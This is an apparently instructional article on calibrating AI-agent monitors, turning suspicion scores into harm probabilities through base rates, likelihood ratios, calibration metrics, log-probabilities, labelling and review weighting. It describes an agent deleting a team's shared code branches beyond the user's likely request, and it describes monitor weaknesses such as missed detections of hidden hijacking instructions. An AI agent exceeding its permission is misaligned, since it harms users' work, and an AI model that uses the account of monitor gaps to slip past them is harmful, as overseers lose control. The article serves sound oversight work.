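# Converting Monitor Suspicion Scores into Calibrated Probabilities of Harm

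## What a suspicion score says and what a harm probability adds

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how suspicious they are. Developers mainly use monitors on AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call outside services for a user, and which take far too many actions for a person to check each one. The monitor's raw output, its suspicion score, may be a number from 0 to 100 that a language model writes down, the log-probability it gives to the word "unsafe", or the output of a small classifier (a probe) that reads the agent's internal activations. Someone must then decide whether to allow the action, block it, or pay a reviewer to look at it. That decision depends on a different quantity, the harm probability, which is the share of actions with a given score that are actually harmful. A calibration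 map is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that converts the score into that probability.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in its coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose a monitor gives this command a suspicion score of 85 out of 100.

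### Why 85 is not 85%

Some scales measure the severity of harm rather than its likelihood. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions from 0 to 10 on severity. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, not a 70% chance of harm.

Other scales look more like probabilities. The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of paired ethical and unethical action sequences, uses a scale from 0 to 100 and suggests treating the score as the probability that the sequence contains something unethical. It also defines 50 as having no idea. With no evidence about an action, the right probability is the base rate, which is the share of actions in the population that are harmful. The two instructions therefore conflict unless that share is 50%, as it is in a benchmark built from matched pairs. Where 1 action in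 1,000 is harmful, "no idea" should be scored 0.1.

Probabilities read off a model's output have a similar weakness. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied nine guard models, which sort prompts and responses into safe and unsafe. They took the model's raw scores z for the two verdict words and rescaled them to sum to one:

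P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The result looks like a probability, but at best it reflects how often such text was unsafe in a training mixture that somebody chose. Often it does not reflect even that frequency. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence, well above their accuracy. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one, although its verdicts were regularly wrong.

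An invented example gives the problem numbers. A developer has 2,000 evaluation actions with known labels, 400 of them harmful (20%), and a monitor that scores each from 0 to 100. In the deployment for which the developer wants probabilities, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The evaluation results, in five bands, are these:

| Score | Mean score | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful | Likelihood ratio |
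|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 10 | 30 | 810 | 3.6% | 0.15 |
| 20–39 | 30 | 40 | 360 | 10% | 0.44 |
| 40–59 | 50 | 95 | 285 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 60–79 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 4 |
| 80–100 | 90 | 135 | 45 | 75% | 12 |

The branch deletion scored 85, which puts it in the bottom row, where 135 of 180 actions (75%) are harmful. So even on the evaluation set, the score is too high if read as a probability of harm. If the developer flags every action that scores 80 or more, the monitor catches 135 of the 400 harmful actions (a recall of 34%) and flags 45 of the 1,600 benign ones (a false-positive rate of 2.8%). Precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 75%.

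### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

For some uses the order of the scores is enough. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) sets an audit budget of 1%: people review the most suspicious hundredth of cases, whatever numbers those cases carry. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful action scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

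AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful action and S⁻ is the score of a benign one. In the running example, the AUROC is about 0.84 if scores in the same band count as ties. Halving every score would turn an 85 into 42.5, but the AUROC would still be about 0.84. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC provides no information about calibration.

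It is a weak guide to alarms as well. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe-based monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. The AUROC was 0.92. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all pairs, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. (The test fell two cases short of the minimum that Gao had fixed in advance, so the zero is a warning more than an estimate.)

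A monitor is calibrated if, of the actions given probability p, a share p turn out harmful:

P(harmful | stated probability = p) = p, for every p that the monitor states

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 should belong to the positive class (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models and found that Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe text best on average, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 13.8 percentage points. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, ranked text slightly less well but had a smaller gap of 8.8 points.

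Calibration without ranking is even easier to produce. A monitor that answers 20% for each of the 2,000 evaluation actions is perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) makes the same point about a classifier that always outputs the class proportions. A useful harm probability needs both calibration and ranking. A calibration map can supply only calibration, because it can't separate harmful and benign actions that have the same score.

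### Measuring calibration

The first plot to look at is the reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins and plots each bin's mean predicted probability against the share of its actions that were harmful. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. If the developer divides the running example's scores by 100, the points are (0.10, 0.036), (0.30, 0.10), (0.50, 0.25), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.75). All of them are below the diagonal, so the predicted probabilities are too high in every bin.

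Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces that picture to one number, the average vertical gap weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |hₖ − pₖ|

where bin k holds nₖ of the N actions, hₖ is the share of them that are harmful and pₖ is their mean stated probability. For the scores divided by 100 it comes to 0.148, or about 15 percentage points. ECE depends on the bins and can hide large errors on rare scores.

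The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. Write y = 1 for a harmful action and y = 0 for a benign one. Both are averages over actions:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

Log loss = mean of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the branch deletion gets p = 0.85 and turns out harmless, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72 and a log loss of 1.90; if it turns out harmful, they are 0.02 and 0.16 (lower is better for both). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the Brier score for safety judges because it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected score. Among actions of which 75% are harmful, a forecast of 0.75 has an average Brier score of 0.1875, and a forecast of 0.90 has an average of 0.21. Log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily because it grows without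 limit as the stated probability of what actually happened nears zero. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50, probably because of very confident errors.

Both scores also reward good ranking, so a low Brier score does not prove calibration. The natural comparison is between the same monitor's scores before and after conversion.

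### A probability belongs to a population

The last column of the table holds the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common a score is among harmful actions than among benign ones:

LR(s) = P(score s | harmful) / P(score s | benign)

For the top band it is (135/400) / (45/1,600) = 12. Bayes' rule connects this number to the harm probability most simply through odds, where the odds of p are p / (1 − p):

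posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds depend only on the base rate, and multiplying them by the score's likelihood ratio, 12, gives the posterior odds. On the evaluation set, the prior odds are 400/1,600 = 0.25, so the posterior odds are 3, which is the 75% probability in the table. In the deployment, the prior odds are 1/999. If the scores of harmful and benign actions are distributed there as they were in the evaluation set, the posterior odds are 12/999 and the harm probability is 1.2%. The monitor and the score are the same in both cases, but the probability is lower in the deployment because a smaller share of actions there are harmful.

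Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is −1.39 for a base rate of 20% and −6.91 for 1 in 1,000. Changing the base rate moves every prediction by the same amount on this scale, and the correction for deployment rests on that fact.

For real monitors too, the probability that a flagged action is dangerous depends on the base rate. Anthropic reports that its monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by staff and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. If the first figure is treated as the false-positive rate, a block is about 0.83/0.004 ≈ 208 times as common among dangerous actions as among benign ones. At the running example's evaluation base rate of 20%, a blocked action would be dangerous with probability 98%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that probability falls to 17%. Neither base rate is Anthropic's,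 and a miss rate from 52 actions is rough. *PreAct-Bench* considers a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate at a base rate of 8%, where only 44% of flags would be right. The 8% comes from malicious user queries, which the paper uses as a stand-in for misbehaviour by models while acknowledging that the two are different.

Some formulas for converting scores into probabilities assume a particular population. LLaDA-Guard (Lek et al.) compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" explain a text, and its score, s, is an estimated log likelihood ratio. It converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), under the stated assumption that there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. A likelihood ratio of 12 then becomes 12/13, or 92%. The same evidence gave 75% and 1.2% earlier, and each figure is correct for its own base rate. A harm probability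 is therefore incomplete without the population it applies to. It also needs a definition of harm, since the branch deletion may count as harmful under one labelling rule and as merely careless under another.

### Confidence in the verdict is something else

Many guard-model papers report a calibration error that does not concern the harm probability at all. Liu and colleagues call a model calibrated when its confidence in the class it predicts matches its accuracy. With two classes that confidence is max(p, 1 − p), so a harm probability of 0.01 counts as 99% confidence in the verdict "safe". Their formula is

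ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the calibration error of verdict confidence under the names top-label classification error and "confidence-ECE". *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) explains that, for two classes, the older notion of calibration concerns the probability of the positive class, which here is harm. Calibrated harm probabilities imply calibrated verdict confidence, but the converse fails because a confidence bin mixes actions judged harmful with actions judged safe, and errors in the two groups can cancel.

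When harm is rare, the calibration errors on harmful and harmless verdicts can cancel almost completely. Suppose 10 of 10,000 deployment actions are harmful, and a second invented monitor gives 100 actions a harm probability of 0.99 and the other 9,900 a probability of 0.01. Its confidence in each verdict is therefore 99%. If 8 of the 100 are harmful and 2 of the 9,900, the monitor makes 92 + 2 = 94 errors. Its accuracy is 99.06%, so its verdict-confidence ECE is 0.06%. Yet only 8% of the actions it gives a 99% chance of harm are harmful. The ECE of the harm probability is about thirty times larger, at 1.9%, but even that looks small unless one examines the bins separately.

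*Socrates Loss* (2026) makes this point in general terms, warning that an ECE based on the top predicted class can hide miscalibration in small classes because large ones dominate the average. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* calls its guard's "harmful probability" well calibrated, citing a calibration error of 4.3%, but the formula compares accuracy with confidence. The guard's harm probabilities may well be good, but that figure cannot establish it. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of the harm probability itself. It defines risk as the probability that a half-written response will end up unsafe, estimates it by sampling 16 continuations, and computes both ECE and Brier score on that risk. If a calibration formula contains accuracy, it usually measures the calibration of the verdict rather than of the harm probability.

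### The order of work

To convert suspicion scores into probabilities of harm, the developer needs a usable score for each action and a calibration set of labelled actions that were not used to build or test the monitor. The developer fits a calibration map to that set using Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression. The resulting probabilities apply to a population like the calibration set, where 20% of actions are harmful in the running example, so the developer then adjusts them to the deployment's base rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer can use the adjusted probabilities to decide which actions to block and which to send to a reviewer, while checking on fresh labels that about 1 in 100 of the actions given a 1% probability are harmful.

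## Preparing the scores and the labelled examples

The score of 85 for the branch deletion could have come from a token probability, a vote, a probe or a number that a language model wrote. These sources differ in how finely they separate actions and in what the developer must store to fit a calibration map later. The labels matter just as much, because the map estimates the probability of whatever the annotators meant by "harmful".

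### Log-probabilities of a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the prompt asks for "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word of the answer, the probabilities at that position can serve as a score. Some of the probability goes to variant spellings and some to unrelated tokens, so the developer adds up the probabilities of each verdict's spellings, then rescales the two totals to sum to one.

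Suppose the monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.42, "Unsafe" 0.26, "safe" 0.12 and everything else 0.20. The score is 0.68/(0.68 + 0.12) = 0.85, the 85 in the running example. Counting only the lower-case spellings would give 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No", adds up, separately for each word, the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain it, ignoring case and spaces. This method fails for "safe" and "unsafe" because "unsafe" contains "safe", so a developer who uses those verdicts needs an explicit list of tokens.

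It is better to store the log-odds, ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe), which are 1.73 for the branch deletion. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 1.00, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 13.8. For this reason, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses language models as verifiers, records both the probability and the log-odds and sets all its thresholds on the log-odds.

That paper also has a sensible rule for missing tokens. Many APIs return only the most likely tokens at each position (a common limit is 20), so when the monitor is confident, the less likely verdict may not make the list. If neither verdict appears, the record is counted as a scoring error and is not given a middling score. If only one appears, the score is kept but the record is counted separately, because the margin between the verdicts is unknown. When the researchers recovered the exact probabilities for 153 such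 records, the less likely verdict had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and only one decision changed. A missing verdict therefore rarely changes a yes-or-no decision, though it creates ties at the extremes. In deployment, an action without a score still needs a decision, and the cautious choice is to send it to a reviewer.

Sometimes the API returns token probabilities that contain almost no information for a calibration map to use. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini for verdicts in JSON, a format that software can parse. At least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. On two of three benchmarks, that probability was no better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and on the third it was worse than chance.

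Reasoning causes a related problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models that judge conflicting evidence, required the model to write its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning had already settled the decision, so the verdict token only repeated it. Forcing the model to answer with a single letter did not help, because the other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. A developer who wants a graded token score should ask for the verdict first. If the reasoning makes the monitor more accurate, it is better to keep it and sample the whole answer several times.

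The wording of the prompt also affects the score. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven models each input with 15 wordings of the same safety question. For a given input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, and most of that variation came from paraphrasing rather than from changes in the answer format. A monitor therefore needs a new calibration map whenever its prompt is reworded.

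One remedy is to average the scores from several prompt wordings. The 15-prompt mean had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaging three prompts gave 60% of the gain over a typical single prompt. One well-chosen prompt with a map fitted to labels did better than the calibrated average on the benchmark that supplied the labels (log loss 0.546 against 0.566), but worse on a second benchmark (0.680 against 0.651). A developer who expects deployment to differ from the calibration set therefore has some reason to average, despite the extra queries.

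For each action, the log should include the log-probabilities of both verdicts, the share of probability that went to other tokens, the full prompt, the exact model version and the decoding settings. The log-probabilities should be unrounded, because precision lost to rounding can't be recovered later.

### When the API hides token probabilities

Many monitors run on commercial models that return only text. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, no Claude model provided log-probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not provide them when reasoning was on.

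A request for log-probabilities can fail without raising an error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the documentation for calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request as "ignored" and the matching field in the reply as always empty, so a script that asks for log-probabilities stores none. OpenAI's interface usually returns an error. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quote a message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. But one user found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request with one setting missing and returned no log-probabilities. The first few stored records are therefore worth checking by hand.

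The standard substitute is to send the same prompt K times and use m/K as the score, where m is the number of "unsafe" answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of exercises meant to resist AI cheating, uses this fraction when an API gives no usable probabilities, and reports it with a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wide when K is small. With 8 "unsafe" answers out of 10, the 95% interval for the underlying probability runs from 44% to 97%.

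Recovering a ranking takes fewer samples than recovering accurate probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated the probabilities of a language model's next tokens by repeated sampling, and the correlation with the true values was 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. Since the calibration map will rescale the votes, four or five samples may be a reasonable number. A single vote is a poor choice because it has only two possible values. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves the sampled verdict out of its main comparison because sampling discards most of the ranking information in the underlying token probabilities.

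Voting also needs randomness, because at a temperature of zero the model always picks its most likely token and all K answers should agree. Newer Claude models don't accept temperatures below 1, which avoids this problem. They also ignore the seed that would make a run repeatable, so the developer has to store every vote.

The raw count of malicious votes is worth keeping because rounding can give different counts the same score. *PreAct-Bench* sampled ten predictions of an agent's next step, then halved the number of malicious ones and rounded up to get a rating from 0 to 5, so one vote and two votes received the same rating. The paper reports that sampling worked better than asking for a rating directly, but in its results the directly stated ratings were closer to human annotators' ratings for all seven models compared. Votes are therefore not always better than a stated number, and a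 developer with labels can try both.

The developer can also score the monitor's written reasoning. Qi and colleagues combined features such as the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict and the share of quoted evidence that appears in the source. On GPT-4.1-mini, the combined score separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, with no extra calls to the model. This score estimates whether a verdict is correct, so the developer must convert it before using it as a score for harm.

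### Stated numbers

The same conversion applies when a monitor outputs a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1. The score is the confidence if the verdict is "unsafe", and one minus the confidence if the verdict is "safe". Without this step, a confident "safe" and a confident "unsafe" would have similar scores, and no calibration map could separate them.

A larger problem is that language models use very few of the numbers available to them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct. For every model tested, confidence tracked correctness better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual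 scale from 0 to 100.

Small models can be worse at stating their confidence. The preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and two of the models never went below 50. Confidence averaged across the models was lower on harder questions, so the models were somewhat sensitive to difficulty, but any single model's stated confidence hardly reflected it. The study used one minimal prompt and always took the most likely token, and a richer prompt might give better results.

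Both studies measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions, whereas a suspicion score describes somebody else's action. When most actions are harmless, a monitor's scores may well cluster near 0 instead of near 100. One can check this by counting the distinct values in one's own scores and calculating the share of actions that received the most common value. Cacioli's screening procedure rejects a score that has fewer than three distinct values, which is a fair test for a monitor too. It also rejects a score that puts more than 95% of replies on one side of 50, but this test does not suit monitors, because a good monitor should score nearly everything low when 1 action in 1,000 is harmful.

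### Why no map can separate tied scores

A calibration map is a function of the score, so two actions with the same score get the same probability. Suppose the monitor in the running example had given a score of exactly 85 to all 180 actions in the top band. The map would give each of them 75%, and that figure would be perfectly calibrated. But reviewers with time for only 90 of the 180 could not use the score to choose which ones to review. They would expect to find 67 or 68 harmful actions, compared with 90 if the score ranked the band perfectly.

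In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested models' stated confidence across 25 combinations of model and dataset. It ranked cases well but offered only 1 to 13 levels at which one could set a threshold, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared a single level. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations where the researchers tried it. In one of them, the area under the precision–recall curve (a measure of ranking) fell from 0.936 to 0.580. Adding random noise didn't help either.

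Only new information about the action can break a tie usefully. When the API returns token probabilities, the cheapest source is the distribution behind the stated number. *PreAct-Bench* uses this to rate how unethical a single step looks on a scale from 0 to 5, taking the expected digit instead of the one the model wrote:

score = (1/5) · Σₖ k · P(k)

Suppose a monitor assigns one action probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the digits 3, 4 and 5, and another action probabilities of 0.9 for 4 and 0.1 for 5. The most likely digit is 4 for both, but after dividing by 5, the expected scores are 0.86 and 0.82.

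The alternative is to ask the model more questions, which takes more compute. Sun and colleagues asked ten sub-questions about each case, using ten calls, and combined the answers with learned weights. This raised the median number of score levels from 6 to 228, which allows finer thresholds, but the ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations and often got worse for strong models.

Their results with token probabilities show why rounding matters. Most of the scores for GPT-4o-mini were above 0.99. Temperature scaling, which preserves the order of the scores, raised the share of cases the system could handle automatically at a 5% error rate from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. The whole gain came from the test's use of a fixed grid of 200 thresholds, which was too coarse to separate scores so close together. The scores were already distinct before scaling, so anyone who stored them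 exactly could have set equivalent thresholds without rescaling.

### Probes and whole trajectories

A probe rarely gives two actions the same score. The probe in *PreAct-Bench* is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and its raw output is a logit, a weighted sum that can take any value. The developer should store the logit rather than the probability, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid function rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, which would give the most suspicious actions the same score. Probes also overfit easily, and their logits on their own training examples tend to be too extreme, which is one reason to keep the calibration set separate.

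Some monitors score a trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions on one task, by the highest score of any step. *PreAct-Bench* applies a yes-or-no version of this rule to a guard model that classifies text token by token, and calls a trajectory unethical if the model marks any token as something other than safe.

The maximum suspicion score in a trajectory tends to rise with the number of steps. If each benign step has an independent 1% chance of scoring above 80, a benign trajectory of 10 steps has a 10% chance of containing such a score, and one of 100 steps has a 63% chance. Real steps resemble each other, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises. The trajectories in *PreAct-Bench* have 5 to 10 steps, so a map from maximum score to probability fitted to them would overstate the danger of long agent runs. The developer should therefore log every step's score and the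 number of steps, and fit the map on trajectories about as long as those in deployment.

Calibrating each step and then using the highest probability for the whole trajectory is also a mistake. If two independent steps each have a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 19% chance that at least one is. The developer can still use the maximum raw score as the input if they fit the map to labels for whole trajectories.

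### Choosing what to label

The labels must describe the same unit as the decision. A system that blocks single commands needs labels for single actions, and one that suspends an agent after the fact needs labels for trajectories. Copying a harmful trajectory's label onto all its actions mislabels the harmless ones. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories of 20 actions each, and 10 of the trajectories contain one harmful action each. The base rate is 1% for trajectories and 0.05% for actions, but copying the labels would make the rate for actions 1%, which is twenty times too high.

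The reverse error is also possible. *PreAct-Bench* consists of sequences in which every early step looks defensible and only the combination points to an unethical end, so annotators who saw the steps one at a time would label them all benign. Annotators should see the same material the monitor receives before it has to decide, or the difference should at least be deliberate. It is deliberate in *PreAct-Bench*, where the monitor receives only the opening steps and the label records how the trajectory ends.

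Then the developer has to choose the event. The branch deletion could get a different label under each of these definitions:

- Harm done: if a colleague had a backup of the branches, no lasting damage followed and the label is benign.
- Policy broken: if the user meant only the local copies, the agent exceeded its permission and the label is harmful.
- Bad intent: nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cause damage, so the label is benign.

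Each definition of harm leads to a different base rate and a different map from scores to probabilities, so a probability fitted to one definition is of little use for the others. The choice of definition should depend on the decision being made. For blocking, the relevant event is that the action would cause harm if it ran. Reviewers have to judge this, because a blocked action has no outcome to observe. For deciding whether to withdraw a model from use, intent may matter more than the damage in any one case.

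Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that calibrating scores to a quantity close to the one of interest can still leave a large error. They compared language-model judges with workers who had rated AI-written responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant acceptable. Calibrating the judges' scores to the workers' mean rating removed nearly all of the average bias. But when the share of acceptable responses was estimated by counting calibrated scores of 7 or more, it was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of a rating of at least 7 reduced the error to 0.1 points or less.

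Predicted means sit closer to the middle of the scale than the ratings they summarise, so applying a threshold near either end to the means gives the wrong count. Suppose a monitor's annotators grade severity from 0 to 10, and the developer wants to block every action graded 7 or above. If half the actions with a given score have a severity of 9 and the rest have a severity of 1, the mean is 5, so a rule based on the mean blocks none of them, although half should be blocked. The developer should first turn the grades into yes-or-no labels at 7, then fit the map to those labels.

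The 0.1 concerns only the overall share, and Lyu and Thompson found that a constant prediction that ignored the judge did about as well on that measure. Calibrating the right event is necessary, but it adds no information to a weak score. In their data, the calibrated judges explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings.

### Annotators who disagree

For 40 trajectories in each of its five domains, *PreAct-Bench* collected judgments from at least two people. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.464 for the yes-or-no label and 0.469 for the scale from 0 to 5. Alpha compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

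α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.464 means two annotators differ on about 27% of cases. Cybersecurity, probably the domain closest to a coding agent's work, had the lowest agreement on the yes-or-no label (0.359), even though its annotators needed a background in the field and the researchers had dropped the weakest performers.

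Disagreement on this scale limits what "calibrated" can mean. With one label per action, a probability of 75% means that a randomly chosen annotator would call such an action harmful three times in four. The remaining quarter may include both actions that are harmless on any reading and actions on which people will never agree. A single label per action cannot distinguish the two, a limitation that Lyu and Thompson accept for their own data, where each response has one rating.

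Collecting several labels per action helps, but the way the developer combines them changes the target probability. If 60% of annotators would call an action harmful, a single annotator will do so with probability 0.60 and a majority of three with probability about 0.65. Either target is legitimate, but the developer should use the same one for fitting and every later check, and keep the individual votes. Written guidance with worked cases, such as a ruling on commands that exceed an ambiguous request, can also prevent some of the disagreement.

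Labelling errors distort the estimated rate of harm most at low scores, where few actions are truly harmful. In the running example's lowest band, 30 of 840 actions are labelled harmful. If annotators wrongly mark 2% of benign actions as harmful, about 16 of those 30 labels are errors, and the true share is about 1.6% rather than 3.6%. Rechecking the harmful labels in the low bands takes little work and corrects most of these errors.

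A language model can label far more actions than people can. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5-mini's labels agreed with the human labels better than the humans agreed with each other (an average alpha of 0.624). But GPT-5-mini had also written the trajectories, which makes the comparison partly circular. A similar risk arises when the labelling model and the monitor belong to the same family, because if both misjudge the same kind of command, the monitor will look well calibrated on the cases it gets wrong.

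### Splitting by task

All the actions from a task should go to the same side of the split between the calibration set and the data used to build or test the monitor. A random split of the rows doesn't keep these sets separate, because actions from one task share a user request, a repository and often the same mistake. If some of them land in the calibration set and others in the test set, a map can score well on the test by fitting peculiarities of those tasks. The ethical and unethical versions of a trajectory in *PreAct-Bench* also share a task, so they belong on the same side.

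Lyu and Thompson split their data so that no task or rater appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They also kept each task's examples together when they fitted calibration maps by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating). They did not split the data by which AI system wrote the responses. A simple regression on word frequencies nearly matched their best judge at ordering responses, and they warn that it may have done so partly by identifying which system wrote each one. For a monitor, the equivalent precaution is to hold out some agent models or some methods of generating attacks, as well as some tasks.

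Grouping can also reduce the effective sample size. If the 2,000 evaluation actions came from 100 tasks with 20 actions each, and the labels within a task had a correlation of 0.2, the developer could estimate the harmful share about as precisely as with 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 417 independent actions.

### When people review only the flagged actions

Evaluation sets are artificial, so developers like to add labels from deployment. Most of those labels come from actions the monitor flagged, because those are the ones reviewers read. In the running example, reviewers who read only the actions scoring 80 or more would find 135 harmful actions among 180 and miss the other 265 harmful ones. If the developer then counted every unreviewed action as benign, the map would give a score of 70 a zero probability of harm, when 50% of actions with that score are harmful.

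The repair is to review a known random share at every score level and to give each reviewed action a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. An action picked with probability 10% stands for ten like it. Suppose the labels of the 2,000 actions were unknown and reviewers could read 480 of them. They might take all of the top band and smaller shares lower down. If the sample happened to match the bands exactly, they would find this:

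| Score | Actions | Share reviewed | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 840 | 10% | 84 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 20–39 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 40–59 | 380 | 20% | 76 | 19 | 5 | 95 |
| 60–79 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 80–100 | 180 | 100% | 180 | 135 | 1 | 135 |
| All | 2,000 | | 480 | 211 | | 400 |

The unweighted estimate of the share of harmful actions is 44% (211 of 480). Weighting the actions gives the correct share of 20% (400 of 2,000). Reviewing actions at random in deployment can help estimate the base rate there in the same way.

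Inside each band the harmful share is right even without weights, because everything in the band had the same chance of selection. The damage appears in quantities that compare bands. The top band's likelihood ratio would come out as (135/211) / (45/269) = 3.8 instead of 12, and at a deployment base rate of 1 in 1,000 the branch deletion would get a harm probability of 0.4% instead of 1.2%. When fitting a map, the developer applies the weights to the loss:

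weighted log loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (probability that action i was selected for review)

Large weights make the estimates noisier. The 3 harmful actions found in the lowest band represent an estimated 30, but because only 84 actions were reviewed, the 95% interval for the harmful share in that band is roughly 0.7% to 10%. Extra reviews help most in low bands that contain many actions, although reviewers will find the work dull and most of the actions harmless.

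Weighting can't correct for a score band that nobody samples, because the weight is the inverse of the selection probability, and the inverse of zero is undefined. Selection within each band also has to be random. If reviewers choose the low-scoring actions that catch their eye, the sample will contain too many harmful actions and too many benign ones that look suspicious, and the weights will multiply the error. Actions that reviewers see because a user complained can stay in the calibration set if every complaint leads to a review. Their selection probability is then 1, so their weight is 1 whatever their score, while actions without a complaint keep the weight of their band. The developer needs to record each action's selection probability at the time of selection, because it is very hard to reconstruct later.

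## Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Once every action in the calibration set has a score and a label, the developer needs a formula that turns one into a probability of the other. Platt scaling is the usual starting point. John Platt devised it around 2000 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose output can be any number and has no meaning as a probability. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

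p = sigmoid(a·x + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

Here x is the suspicion score on the log-odds scale. A probe's logit or a difference of token log-probabilities can go in as it is. A stated score s from 0 to 100 first becomes x = ln(s / (100 − s)). In terms of log-odds, the formula is a straight line:

logit(p) = a·x + b

If the slope a is below 1, it pulls every prediction towards a probability of 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. The intercept b shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount, which corrects a monitor that leans towards flagging or passing.

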